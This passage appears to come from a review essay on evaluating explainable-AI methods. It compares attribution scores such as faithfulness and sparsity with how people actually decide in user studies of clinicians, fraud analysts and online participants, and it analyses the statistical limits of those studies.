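| Marginal | values from one random case | 4.40 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | each value from a separate random case | 4.98 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | values from similar cases | 5.68 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | values from an altered case with another outcome | 5.17 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
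| Filtered conditional | values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 2.15 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation. If participants called the average explanation clear 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise that to 70% and one of 0.68 would lower it to about 50%.

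The filtered conditional version had the best sparsity rank and the best insertion score, and the zero baseline came second on both, but participants found these two the least clear. The version they rated clearest, joint-marginal, tied for the lowest insertion score. Across all eight versions, the rank correlation between insertion score and clarity is about −0.67, though with so few versions that could be chance.

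No version reliably changed accuracy. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. The paper warns that this creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Higher confidence is only indirect evidence of that bias. The paper does not report whether participants followed wrong scores more often when they had an explanation, which would be direct evidence.

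The approximation is another reason for caution about the confidence results. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more thorough calculation in 82% of cases for the joint-marginal version, 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. Participants were most confident with the conditional and counterfactual versions, which most often gave the longest bar to the wrong feature.

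### Predicting clarity and confidence from the scores

Averages for eight versions hide a lot, because a version that gives a sparse explanation of one case may give a diffuse one of the next. The researchers therefore also ran a regression at the level of individual cases. In simplified form it was:

log odds of "clear" = a + b · (property scores) + c · (case difficulty, experience) + u

The term u adjusts for each participant's rating habits, since some people call nearly everything clear. A regression that includes a term like this for related observations is called a "mixed-effects" model. The coefficients b show whether explanations with higher scores seemed clearer when the cases were equally hard and the participants equally experienced. A similar regression predicted confidence.

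None of the standard properties had a positive association with clarity or confidence. The paper concludes from a negative coefficient for sparsity that people felt less confident with sparser explanations, but this conclusion may be backwards. The audit measures sparsity by dividing the sum of the attributions' sizes by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one feature has all the attribution and √d if d features share it equally, so a lower number means a sparser explanation. If the researchers put this number into the regression unchanged, the negative coefficient means that people felt more confident with sparser explanations. The paper does not say whether they reversed the scale.

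Participants also couldn't see how many features an explanation contained, because the chart always had four bars. If four features have attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other 50 have zero, the sparsity measure is 1.8. If the other 50 have 0.2 each, the measure rises to 3.5, but the bars stay the same. Robustness was just as hard to see, because the screen showed one case at a time. The audit is therefore a weak test of whether short or robust explanations are easier to use.

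### An outcome that hardly varies

Neither regression used the property scores to predict accuracy, and one that did would probably have shown no relationship. If people decide equally well with every explanation, even a good score cannot predict which one leads to better decisions.

Small differences in accuracy cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the true accuracies under the eight versions are close to 80%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the 3,735 reviews were spread evenly over the eight versions and the condition without explanations, each would have about 415, and chance would typically move each measured accuracy by 2 points. Only about 6% of the variation in measured accuracy would then come from true differences between the versions. By the same rule as for noisy measures, a property that ordered the versions perfectly by true accuracy would show a correlation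 of about 0.25 with measured accuracy, which is too small to detect with eight versions.

The audit doesn't establish that the accuracies are equal either. If participants are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with the joint-marginal version is about 76% to 87%. A bank would pay for an explanation that raised accuracy to 87% and withdraw one that lowered it to 76%. A study would need about 2,800 independent reviews of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions.

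The model's mistakes had a much larger effect. The odds of a correct decision fell by about four fifths for each unit of error in the model's score, on the audit's scale. People were mostly wrong where the model was wrong, and none of the eight versions reliably helped them notice its mistakes.

"Decoupled" therefore fairly describes one result. People who saw four bars of a Shapley explanation of tabular data did not find it clearer, or feel more confident, when it scored better on the standard measures. This result doesn't cover images or text. It also can't show that accurate explanations are no more useful than inaccurate ones, because all eight versions were serious attempts to explain the model and the audit included no deliberately bad explanation for comparison.

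### Experiments in which performance did vary

An older experiment did include bad explanations. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), crowd workers read movie reviews and posts from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism, and guessed how a neural network had classified each text, a task called forward simulation. An explanation method had highlighted the 10 or 20 words that mattered most to the network, except in one condition where the highlighted words were chosen at random.

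The deletion score here is the average drop in the probability the network gives its answer as the top ten words are removed, so higher is better. The number after LIME is how many altered copies of the text it used. Word omission deletes each word in turn, and saliency uses the network's gradient.

| Highlighted words | Deletion score, movies | Correct guesses, movies | Deletion score, newsgroups | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
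|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 52% | 0.011 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 | 0.213 | 80% | 0.128 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 | 0.243 | 85% | 0.139 | 76% |
| Word omission | 0.244 | 87% | 0.142 | 74% |
| Saliency | 0.244 | 85% | 0.142 | 79% |

The deletion score predicted performance. Nguyen confirmed this by replacing eight of the ten highlighted words in good explanations with random ones. For movie reviews, the deletion score fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and correct guesses fell from 86% to 65%.

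The scores predict accuracy mostly because they separate random words from all the other methods, and to a lesser extent because they separate less thorough and more thorough versions of LIME. The best three methods have nearly identical scores, and the small differences in accuracy between them are inconsistent across the two datasets. An experiment comparing only those three would have produced results much like the Shapley audit's. For individual movie reviews, the correlation between the deletion score and the share of correct guesses was modest, between 0.15 and 0.37 depending on whether the network was right and which answer it gave.

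For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.16). Nguyen suggests that the network had learned misleading cues. In one email from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thanks", "mail" and "question", which were more common in the Christian group. The explanation scored well on the deletion measure because removing a few of these words changed the network's answer. But the workers could see that the email came from an atheist forum, and wrongly guessed that the network had classified it that way too.

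Faithfulness scores have done worse with images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares attribution methods on three image datasets by their practical usefulness. On ImageNet no method improved on the baseline, so the paper disregards the usefulness scores there because they left nothing to predict, which is also why the Shapley audit could not have tested accuracy. Attribution methods did help on the other two datasets, but the paper judges all three faithfulness measures it tried, including deletion and insertion, to be poor predictors of usefulness. A deletion score may therefore be good enough to reject nonsense but not to choose between serious methods, which is usually the choice a team faces when deciding which explanation to deploy.

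### Evidence from clinicians

Guessing a classifier's answer is also very different from professional work. Medicine has more studies of professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. These results look far better than the Shapley audit's, partly because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations.

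One of the improvements comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8 percentage point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heatmaps during their shifts and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rate both studies among the few with a low risk of bias. Nearly two thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer.

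Explanations can improve clinicians' accuracy, though. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on diseased and healthy cases) of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The study compared having explanations with not having them, so it can't show which property made the explanations useful. Testing a property score would have required giving the dermatologists several explanations with different scores.

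The choice of score would also matter, because faithfulness measures disagree on medical scans too. In the breast MRI tests of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, had the best deletion score overall, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better when only the most strongly highlighted regions counted. Changing what replaced the deleted regions also changed the ranking.

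Other clinical studies compare scores with clinicians' opinions. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, both were poor. Scores for the overlap between the model's heatmaps and the areas that seven radiologists considered relevant ranged from only 0.05 to 0.41. The radiologists complained of vague and misplaced highlights; five distrusted the model completely and the other two leaned toward distrust. But overlap measures plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a bad model should look implausible. The heatmaps may therefore have worked well if they led the radiologists to distrust a bad model. The study didn't measure whether the radiologists made better diagnoses, so we can't tell.

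Plausibility did not predict trust nearly as well among dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how much the features clinicians gave as reasons for a diagnosis overlapped with those in the AI's explanation. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between this overlap and the clinician's trust was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

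*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a meta-analysis of 62 studies, reports a seemingly stronger link. Trust was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with accurate models and high explanation fidelity than in studies that did not score their explanations. The difference could come entirely from the more accurate models or from more careful research teams. Isolating the effect of fidelity would require comparing high-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations of the same model.

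Even if property scores were well established as predictors of trust, trust would be a poor substitute for performance. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) found that explanations in 31 clinical evaluations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence but often increased mental effort too. In one experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's answers on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong, so more trust would have made their performance worse.

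Clinicians' own reports of what helps them are no more reliable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians who received safe and unsafe treatment recommendations in a simulation. The physicians' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the accompanying explanations. An automated score that learns from people's opinions, such as the one in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, may therefore predict very well which explanations people prefer and still select one that nobody uses when making an important decision.

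Few clinical studies collect the data needed for a better test of whether property scores predict how much explanations help. Such a study has to both score its explanations and measure how well people decide with them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 review of 61 studies, found only eight that evaluated explanations quantitatively, and none of those formally tested faithfulness. In sixteen of the 61, clinicians or other readers assessed cases or the model's outputs.

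## Do simplified user studies predict performance on the real task?

Researchers who test explanations on people often use forward simulation, the guessing task from Nguyen's experiment. Banks don't employ people to guess a model's output, so forward simulation is informative for the bank only if explanations that help people predict the model also help them make better decisions.

### The same explanations with two different questions

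*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals and almost the same explanations. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

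In the simulation experiment, 183 participants saw the photograph, the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 65 participants saw the photograph, the AI's answer and an explanation, and judged the meal for themselves. Everyone used both kinds of explanation and then compared them.

| | Simulation: similar meals | Simulation: ingredients | Decision: similar meals | Decision: ingredients |
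|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Participants who trusted it more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI gave a wrong explanation or answer | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The simulation participants preferred explanations that showed similar meals, but the decision participants preferred explanations that showed ingredients. A team choosing by preference would therefore have deployed a different explanation depending on which group it asked. The ingredients were the more dangerous choice, because people who saw them accepted the AI's mistakes more often. The simulation participants happened to prefer the safer explanation, but nothing in their performance showed that it was safer.

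Neither experiment showed a real difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations. In the simulation experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either one. In the decision experiment, the success rates on the AI's right and wrong answers imply an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients. Simulation was therefore not misleading about average accuracy, but it failed to predict what people would prefer and how they would cope with errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

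Explanations did help in the decision experiment. People who saw the AI's answers with explanations judged the meals correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a smaller group that saw only the answers and 46% for another smaller group that had no AI. Even so, anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preference reversed because simulation forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. They also watched 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as the simulation participants had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention in the same way. A sample of 11, mostly graduate students, can't settle this, but the result suggests that think-aloud studies may misrepresent how explanations work in practice.

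### Predicting a model and correcting it

The two meal experiments used different participants, but in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the same people did both kinds of task. The researchers recruited 1,250 online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The researchers chose apartments so that both versions of the model predicted the same price for nearly all of them. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

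People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions but not at using them, which suggests that simulation doesn't measure useful understanding. On ten ordinary apartments, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who worked with a hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by following the model.

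The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination. Participants who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000, corrected this mistake less than participants who could not.

Simulation did identify the worst presentation. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output and also made the largest errors on the prices of ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment. Simulation may therefore resemble the deletion score in Nguyen's experiment, which was useful for rejecting bad explanations but not for choosing between good ones.

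The harm from showing the coefficients also depended on the procedure. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference between participants who saw the coefficients and those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. A bank that measured only how well its staff could simulate the model would not detect this harm.

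### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

These participants were lay people with little at stake. Two experiments on fraud detection used professionals doing nearly their normal work. Both involved the same online retailer, three analysts, type of model and three explanation methods, but they led to different conclusions.

The retailer's model gives every payment a risk score. The system approves payments with low scores and blocks those with very high scores, and analysts review the uncertain ones in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed six features. The researchers selected the transactions so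 that half were fraudulent.

The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone and 51.0% with the score, which is about chance. With explanations, they were right between 56.5% and 59.7% of the time. The score seems to have misled them, and the explanations may have partly corrected this. But the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, although the later paper describes it as if it were.

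Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought the experiment closer to the analysts' job. They restored the real fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%. They let analysts escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two kinds of meaningless explanation, used 500 transactions for each condition, and measured how much money the decisions lost. In the table, regret is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. (It compares the analysts with perfect decision-makers, not one explanation with the best available explanation.)

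| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Time per case | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data alone | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
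| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score significantly improved accuracy and speed. No explanation significantly improved accuracy or regret beyond the score alone, and TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models) and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. The measured incremental utility of all three real methods was negative in time and money, though the differences in money could be due to chance.

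The error rates that Jesus and colleagues report allow a rough check of how much of the disagreement comes from the fraud rate. If the analysts had made errors at the same rates but only 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures are 77%, 82% and 81% to 83%. The fraud rate thus accounts for most of the difference in two of the three stages, but not for the poor result with the score alone, which made the explanations look helpful. That result came from only about 200 reviews, around half of them of legitimate transactions. It may have been due to chance, or the analysts may still have been getting used to the score.

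The ranking of the three methods also changed between experiments. In the first, analysts were slowest with LIME and significantly faster with TreeInterpreter, and they gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide quickly. In the second, they were fastest with LIME, most confident with it, and most satisfied with the information on the screen. The questions had changed, and ratings tended to rise during the second experiment, so these reversals don't prove that the analysts changed their minds about LIME. But if a ranking of explanation methods doesn't hold in a second experiment with the same analysts, it is unlikely to transfer to another company.

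### Counting money instead of correct decisions

In the table, LIME has the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. Both can be true because the two kinds of error have very different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues express these costs as multiples of the transaction's value:

- An approved legitimate sale is worth 4. The retailer earns the sale itself (1) and expects the customer's later purchases to be worth three times as much (3).
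- A false alarm, which blocks a legitimate sale, costs 0.8. Half of the blocked customers are assumed to abandon the purchase (0.5), and one in ten never comes back (0.1 × 3 = 0.3).
- A missed fraud costs 3, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge and may attract more fraud.
- A blocked fraud neither earns nor costs anything.

The formula is then:

regret = (0.8 × value of false alarms + 3 × value of missed frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

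(The paper prints the weight for a missed fraud as −3, but the formula only makes sense with +3.)

Suppose the analysts review 100 transactions of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × 4 = 340. With the first explanation, the analysts raise ten false alarms and miss seven frauds. They are right 83% of the time and lose 10 × 0.8 + 7 × 3 = 29, so the regret is 8.5%. With the second, they raise four false alarms and miss nine frauds. Their accuracy rises to 87%, but they lose 4 × 0.8 + 9 × 3 = 30.2, and the regret rises to 8.9%. Anyone choosing by benchmark accuracy would select the second explanation, even though it costs the retailer more.

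Accuracy is also a flawed measure here because an analyst who approved everything without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any condition in the table. That analyst would have a regret of 13.2%.

The choice between the two explanations in the example depends on the weights. The second explanation leads to six fewer false alarms but two more missed frauds, so it is cheaper if a missed fraud costs less than 2.4 times the transaction value. The retailer's weight of 3 came from conversations with the analysts, not from data, and the researchers had no data to distinguish blocked customers who give up from those who pay with another card. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recalculated regret with many other weights, including costs from 1 to 6 for a missed fraud, and found no significant difference between conditions with any combination. The finding that explanations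 brought no detectable benefit therefore does not depend on the exact weights, though a ranking of the explanations might.

The analysts said their goals also change. Managers tell them what to prioritise, and the pressure to decide quickly is different on Black Friday, so a retailer may need different formulas in November and February.

### Meaningless explanations as a control

An experiment can measure the incremental utility of explanations only if people in one condition see the model's output without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study that had no such condition. Five anaesthetists in that study predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better with an AI and its SHAP explanations than without either.

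An extra panel on the screen might make people slow down and think, whatever it contains, and a comparison with the output alone can't rule this out. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information, tests for this effect. The fraud experiment used two kinds of placebo. Random explanations listed features drawn at random from those available, and irrelevant ones listed facts such as the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the IP address.

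The analysts reported less confidence with both kinds of placebo than with the real methods, and rated the information on the screen as much worse, although the data and the score were still there. But their decisions were about as good. Regret was 9.0% with random explanations and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real ones. Analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, yet there is no sign that LIME improved their decisions. The Shapley audit, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

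Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes to the time for every escalated case. If the averages in the table include this penalty, as the description of the method implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per case came from analysts escalating fewer cases (by 3.7 percentage points), and only about 6 came from quicker reviews. On the same assumption, reviews took about 10 seconds longer with TreeSHAP explanations than with the score alone, and about 11 seconds longer with random explanations. The random explanations seem faster overall only because analysts escalated fewer cases with them. The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time the random ones appeared, but the review times give little support to this idea.

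Placebos do not always match real explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) studied 189 online participants learning at what age people should start claiming US Social Security, a state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a placebo that told them nothing new, and a third saw an "actionable" explanation with information about how the best age is determined. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

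Participants who had seen actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen placebos, but not significantly smaller errors than those who had seen no explanations (p = 0.07). They also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. Placebos were no better than no explanations. Participants rated placebos and actionable explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

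Ratings didn't predict performance well in either experiment. The fraud analysts could tell real explanations from placebos but didn't make better decisions with the real ones. The pension participants did make better decisions with real explanations, though they didn't rate them higher. The pension study also had an advantage, because participants could learn rules from its explanations and use them on the next case. An experienced analyst learns much less from a list of six features that made one payment suspicious.

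### How large an effect could the fraud experiment have missed?

The experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. For two conditions with n independent reviews each and accuracy near p, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.82 and n = 500, the smallest detectable difference is 6.8 percentage points. The factor of 2.8 assumes the usual 5% significance level, but Amarasinghe and colleagues used 10%, which lowers the figure to about 6 points. The experiment could therefore detect an effect about as large as the score's, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but would probably have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points from an explanation.

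The study was even less able to detect differences in money lost. A similar calculation, using the error rates from the score-only condition and assuming transactions of equal value, gives a detectable difference of about 4 percentage points of regret, when total regret was only 8.9%. The study would more likely than not have missed an explanation that cut the retailer's losses by a quarter. Unequal transaction values make the regret estimate even noisier.

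These figures treat the reviews as independent, but the same three analysts made all of them. Every analyst worked in every condition, so a generally careless analyst does not bias the comparison, but analysts react differently to explanations. In interviews, one said they checked each explanation carefully, while another said they had become much faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense. The partner organisation had only these three analysts available for this work, so the experiment describes that team well, but reviewing more transactions would not show how another team would react.

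The order of the conditions is also a problem. The analysts always worked with the data alone first, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Any improvement through practice therefore favours the later conditions, so the score may have helped less than the table suggests, and the placebos may look better than they would have if they had come first.

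Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can change a study's result. The contrast between the two experiments supports this in general but doesn't show which choice mattered, because the fraud rate, the options, the number of transactions and the outcome measure all changed together. Testing each change separately would have required several more experiments with the same three people. Experiments with simulated users would be easier to run, but Jesus and colleagues warn that these simulations are often based on developers' intuitions about how people behave.

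Even the second experiment simplified the real task. The analysts had fewer cases to review in the available time than at work and received no feedback on their mistakes. At least some seem to have checked the features in the explanations more thoroughly than they normally would, which may account for part of the delay that explanations caused.

### Effects that repeat across tasks

Some results from simplified studies hold up when the conditions change. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation slow to use. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether a change in the alien's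 situation would change the recommendation. The analysis included only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took for each addition.

| Addition to the explanation | Medical setting | Food setting |
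|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts slowed people down most, in both settings and in all three tasks. Length had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only one setting (the paper's text and table disagree about which). Repetition had no significant effect in either. A method that shortens explanations by inventing new terms could therefore make them slower to read.

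Contrary to their expectations, Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when an explanation defined a concept and then used its name in the rules than when the rules spelled out the full condition each time. For example, a bank's explanation might define a "stretched borrower" as someone with high debt and a new job, and then use that phrase in its rules.

This is good evidence that an explanation property can have the same effect in more than one task, but the tasks and settings were closely related. The medical and food questions had the same logical structure with different words. All three tasks required participants to work through the rules, and Lage and colleagues think that people who checked a recommendation or judged a change first simulated the system's answer. In contrast, a fraud analyst can decide without reading the explanation. None of the variations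 had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The researchers would expect the explanations that took longer to use to cause more mistakes under a strict time limit.

The apartment experiments show a similar limit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, a tenfold change. The two-feature model with visible coefficients was again the easiest to predict, and participants who saw coefficients again corrected the model less on the apartment with three bathrooms. But making the model easier to predict did not improve participants' estimates of the price in either experiment.

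A simplified study therefore measures the effort of reading an explanation more reliably than it measures the explanation's usefulness. Reading the explanation is likely to take effort in any setting, although experts who already know the concepts may need less. Its usefulness depends on whether it gives people information that changes their decisions, and a task in which they only predict the model's output does not measure that.

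## Why can a property help on a benchmark and fail in an application?

How well people decide depends on more than the explanation in front of them. The outcome can be written as

U = g(q, t, u)

where q stands for the explanation's actual properties, t for the task and u for the user. A benchmark fixes one task and one group of users, and it replaces q with a score that a formula computes. There are five ways for a property that helped there to fail elsewhere. The score may not measure the intended property, the new task may need a different one, the model's prediction may be enough on its own, users may be unable to take the explanation in, or developers may have learned to raise the score without improving anything.

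### A formula that rewards the wrong answer

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, a good model has to use age to correct the reading. To put invented figures on this, let normal pressure be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the model's output be the excess:

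f = pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

The model outputs 20 for both a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 155. Age doesn't help a doctor tell who has the disease. But if the average patient is 55, the older patient's age gets an attribution of −7.5, which a doctor could easily read as evidence that old age protects against the disease. On a deletion test, an explanation that lists age scores better than one that omits it, because resetting her age to 55 while leaving her blood pressure at 155 moves the output from 20 to 27.5.

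Haufe and colleagues call a feature like age a suppressor. It improves predictions by removing noise from another feature, but has no statistical association with what the model predicts. They report that LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and common forms of SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. Using a simple model doesn't prevent the problem, since the coefficient of −0.5 misleads a reader just as easily.

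Whether the attribution to age is a mistake depends on what the user needs it for. It misleads the doctor, but an engineer who wants to delete unused inputs from a database needs to know that the model uses age. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from some other feature. The difference matters to an officer who enforces a rule against unequal treatment of equally good candidates, but not to one who enforces a ban on any use of the attribute.

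Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the problem an explanation has to solve before they design a method. They argue that researchers now usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses. The inventors of LIME, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so its output became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically, and test it on data with known answers before considering robustness and similar qualities.

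Haufe and colleagues also want any feature with non-zero importance to be statistically associated with the real-world target, and they regard this as necessary for every purpose they discuss. That seems too strict for the rejected loan applicant, who needs to change the model's output. She could do so by changing a suppressor, if it is one she can change, even though this would not make her a better risk. Their general demand for a precise problem statement still holds, because this objection depends on stating her problem precisely. But they acknowledge that nobody can formally verify that a formal definition matches what the users meant.

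### One feature and two opposite answers

A model with a single feature is enough to reverse which explanation is better. Let x be an applicant's savings in units of $10,000, and let the bank's score be

f(x) = x + 0.2 sin(20x)

The score rises with savings overall, but it also oscillates about every $3,100. Its slope is 1 + 4 cos(20x), where x is savings in units of $10,000. For an applicant with savings of $1,571, 20x = π and the slope is −3. One explanation gives her this local slope, and another gives her the overall trend of 1.

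| | $100 more (a step of 0.01) | $5,000 more (a step of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in the score | −0.03 | +0.61 |
| Change implied by the slope of −3 | −0.03 | −1.50 |
| Change implied by the trend of 1 | +0.01 | +0.50 |

If the applicant can save $5,000, following the slope would lead her to do the wrong thing. The trend is no help to an engineer checking whether the model treats nearly identical applicants sensibly, because the fault doesn't show up in it. The right answer changes sign when the step is about $1,240.

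Over steps of $100, the slope is almost perfectly faithful, but it is far from robust, since at $3,142, half a ripple away, it is +5. The trend is perfectly robust because it never changes. On a benchmark that tests small steps, faithfulness would therefore help and choosing the most robust explanation would hurt, but applicants planning large changes would do better with the trend.

We could also fix this in the faithfulness formula by measuring error over a larger distance, but to choose that distance we need to know how large a change the user has in mind. Over steps of $5,000, the trend has a squared error of about 0.01 and the slope about 4.4, so the right explanation, the trend, would again score as more faithful.

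*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can always point users to a change that helps them and also be robust, meaning that its attributions vary continuously with the input. Suppose a bank approves loans up to $10,000 and secured loans from $18,000, but nothing in between, and applicants will change their request by at most $5,000. Someone who asks for $12,000 has to ask for less, and someone who asks for $16,000 has to ask for more. Between $13,000 and $15,000 either change works, but the attribution still has to recommend one, so it can't be zero. It therefore has to jump from negative to positive somewhere in that range, and two nearly identical applicants will get opposite advice.

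A related conflict arises when the bank retrains its model. If the old and new models are equally accurate but rank income and rent in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both unless it leaves that pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, generalizes this argument into a theorem and shows that it applies when features are strongly correlated.

### What a complete attribution can't reveal

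Most applicants would see something like a SHAP value rather than the slope or the trend. Theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues limit what anyone can infer from such a value. They apply to methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average output) and linear (if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs). They also assume that the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In effect, it must be possible to change a model's outputs near one applicant without changing her own score or the average score.

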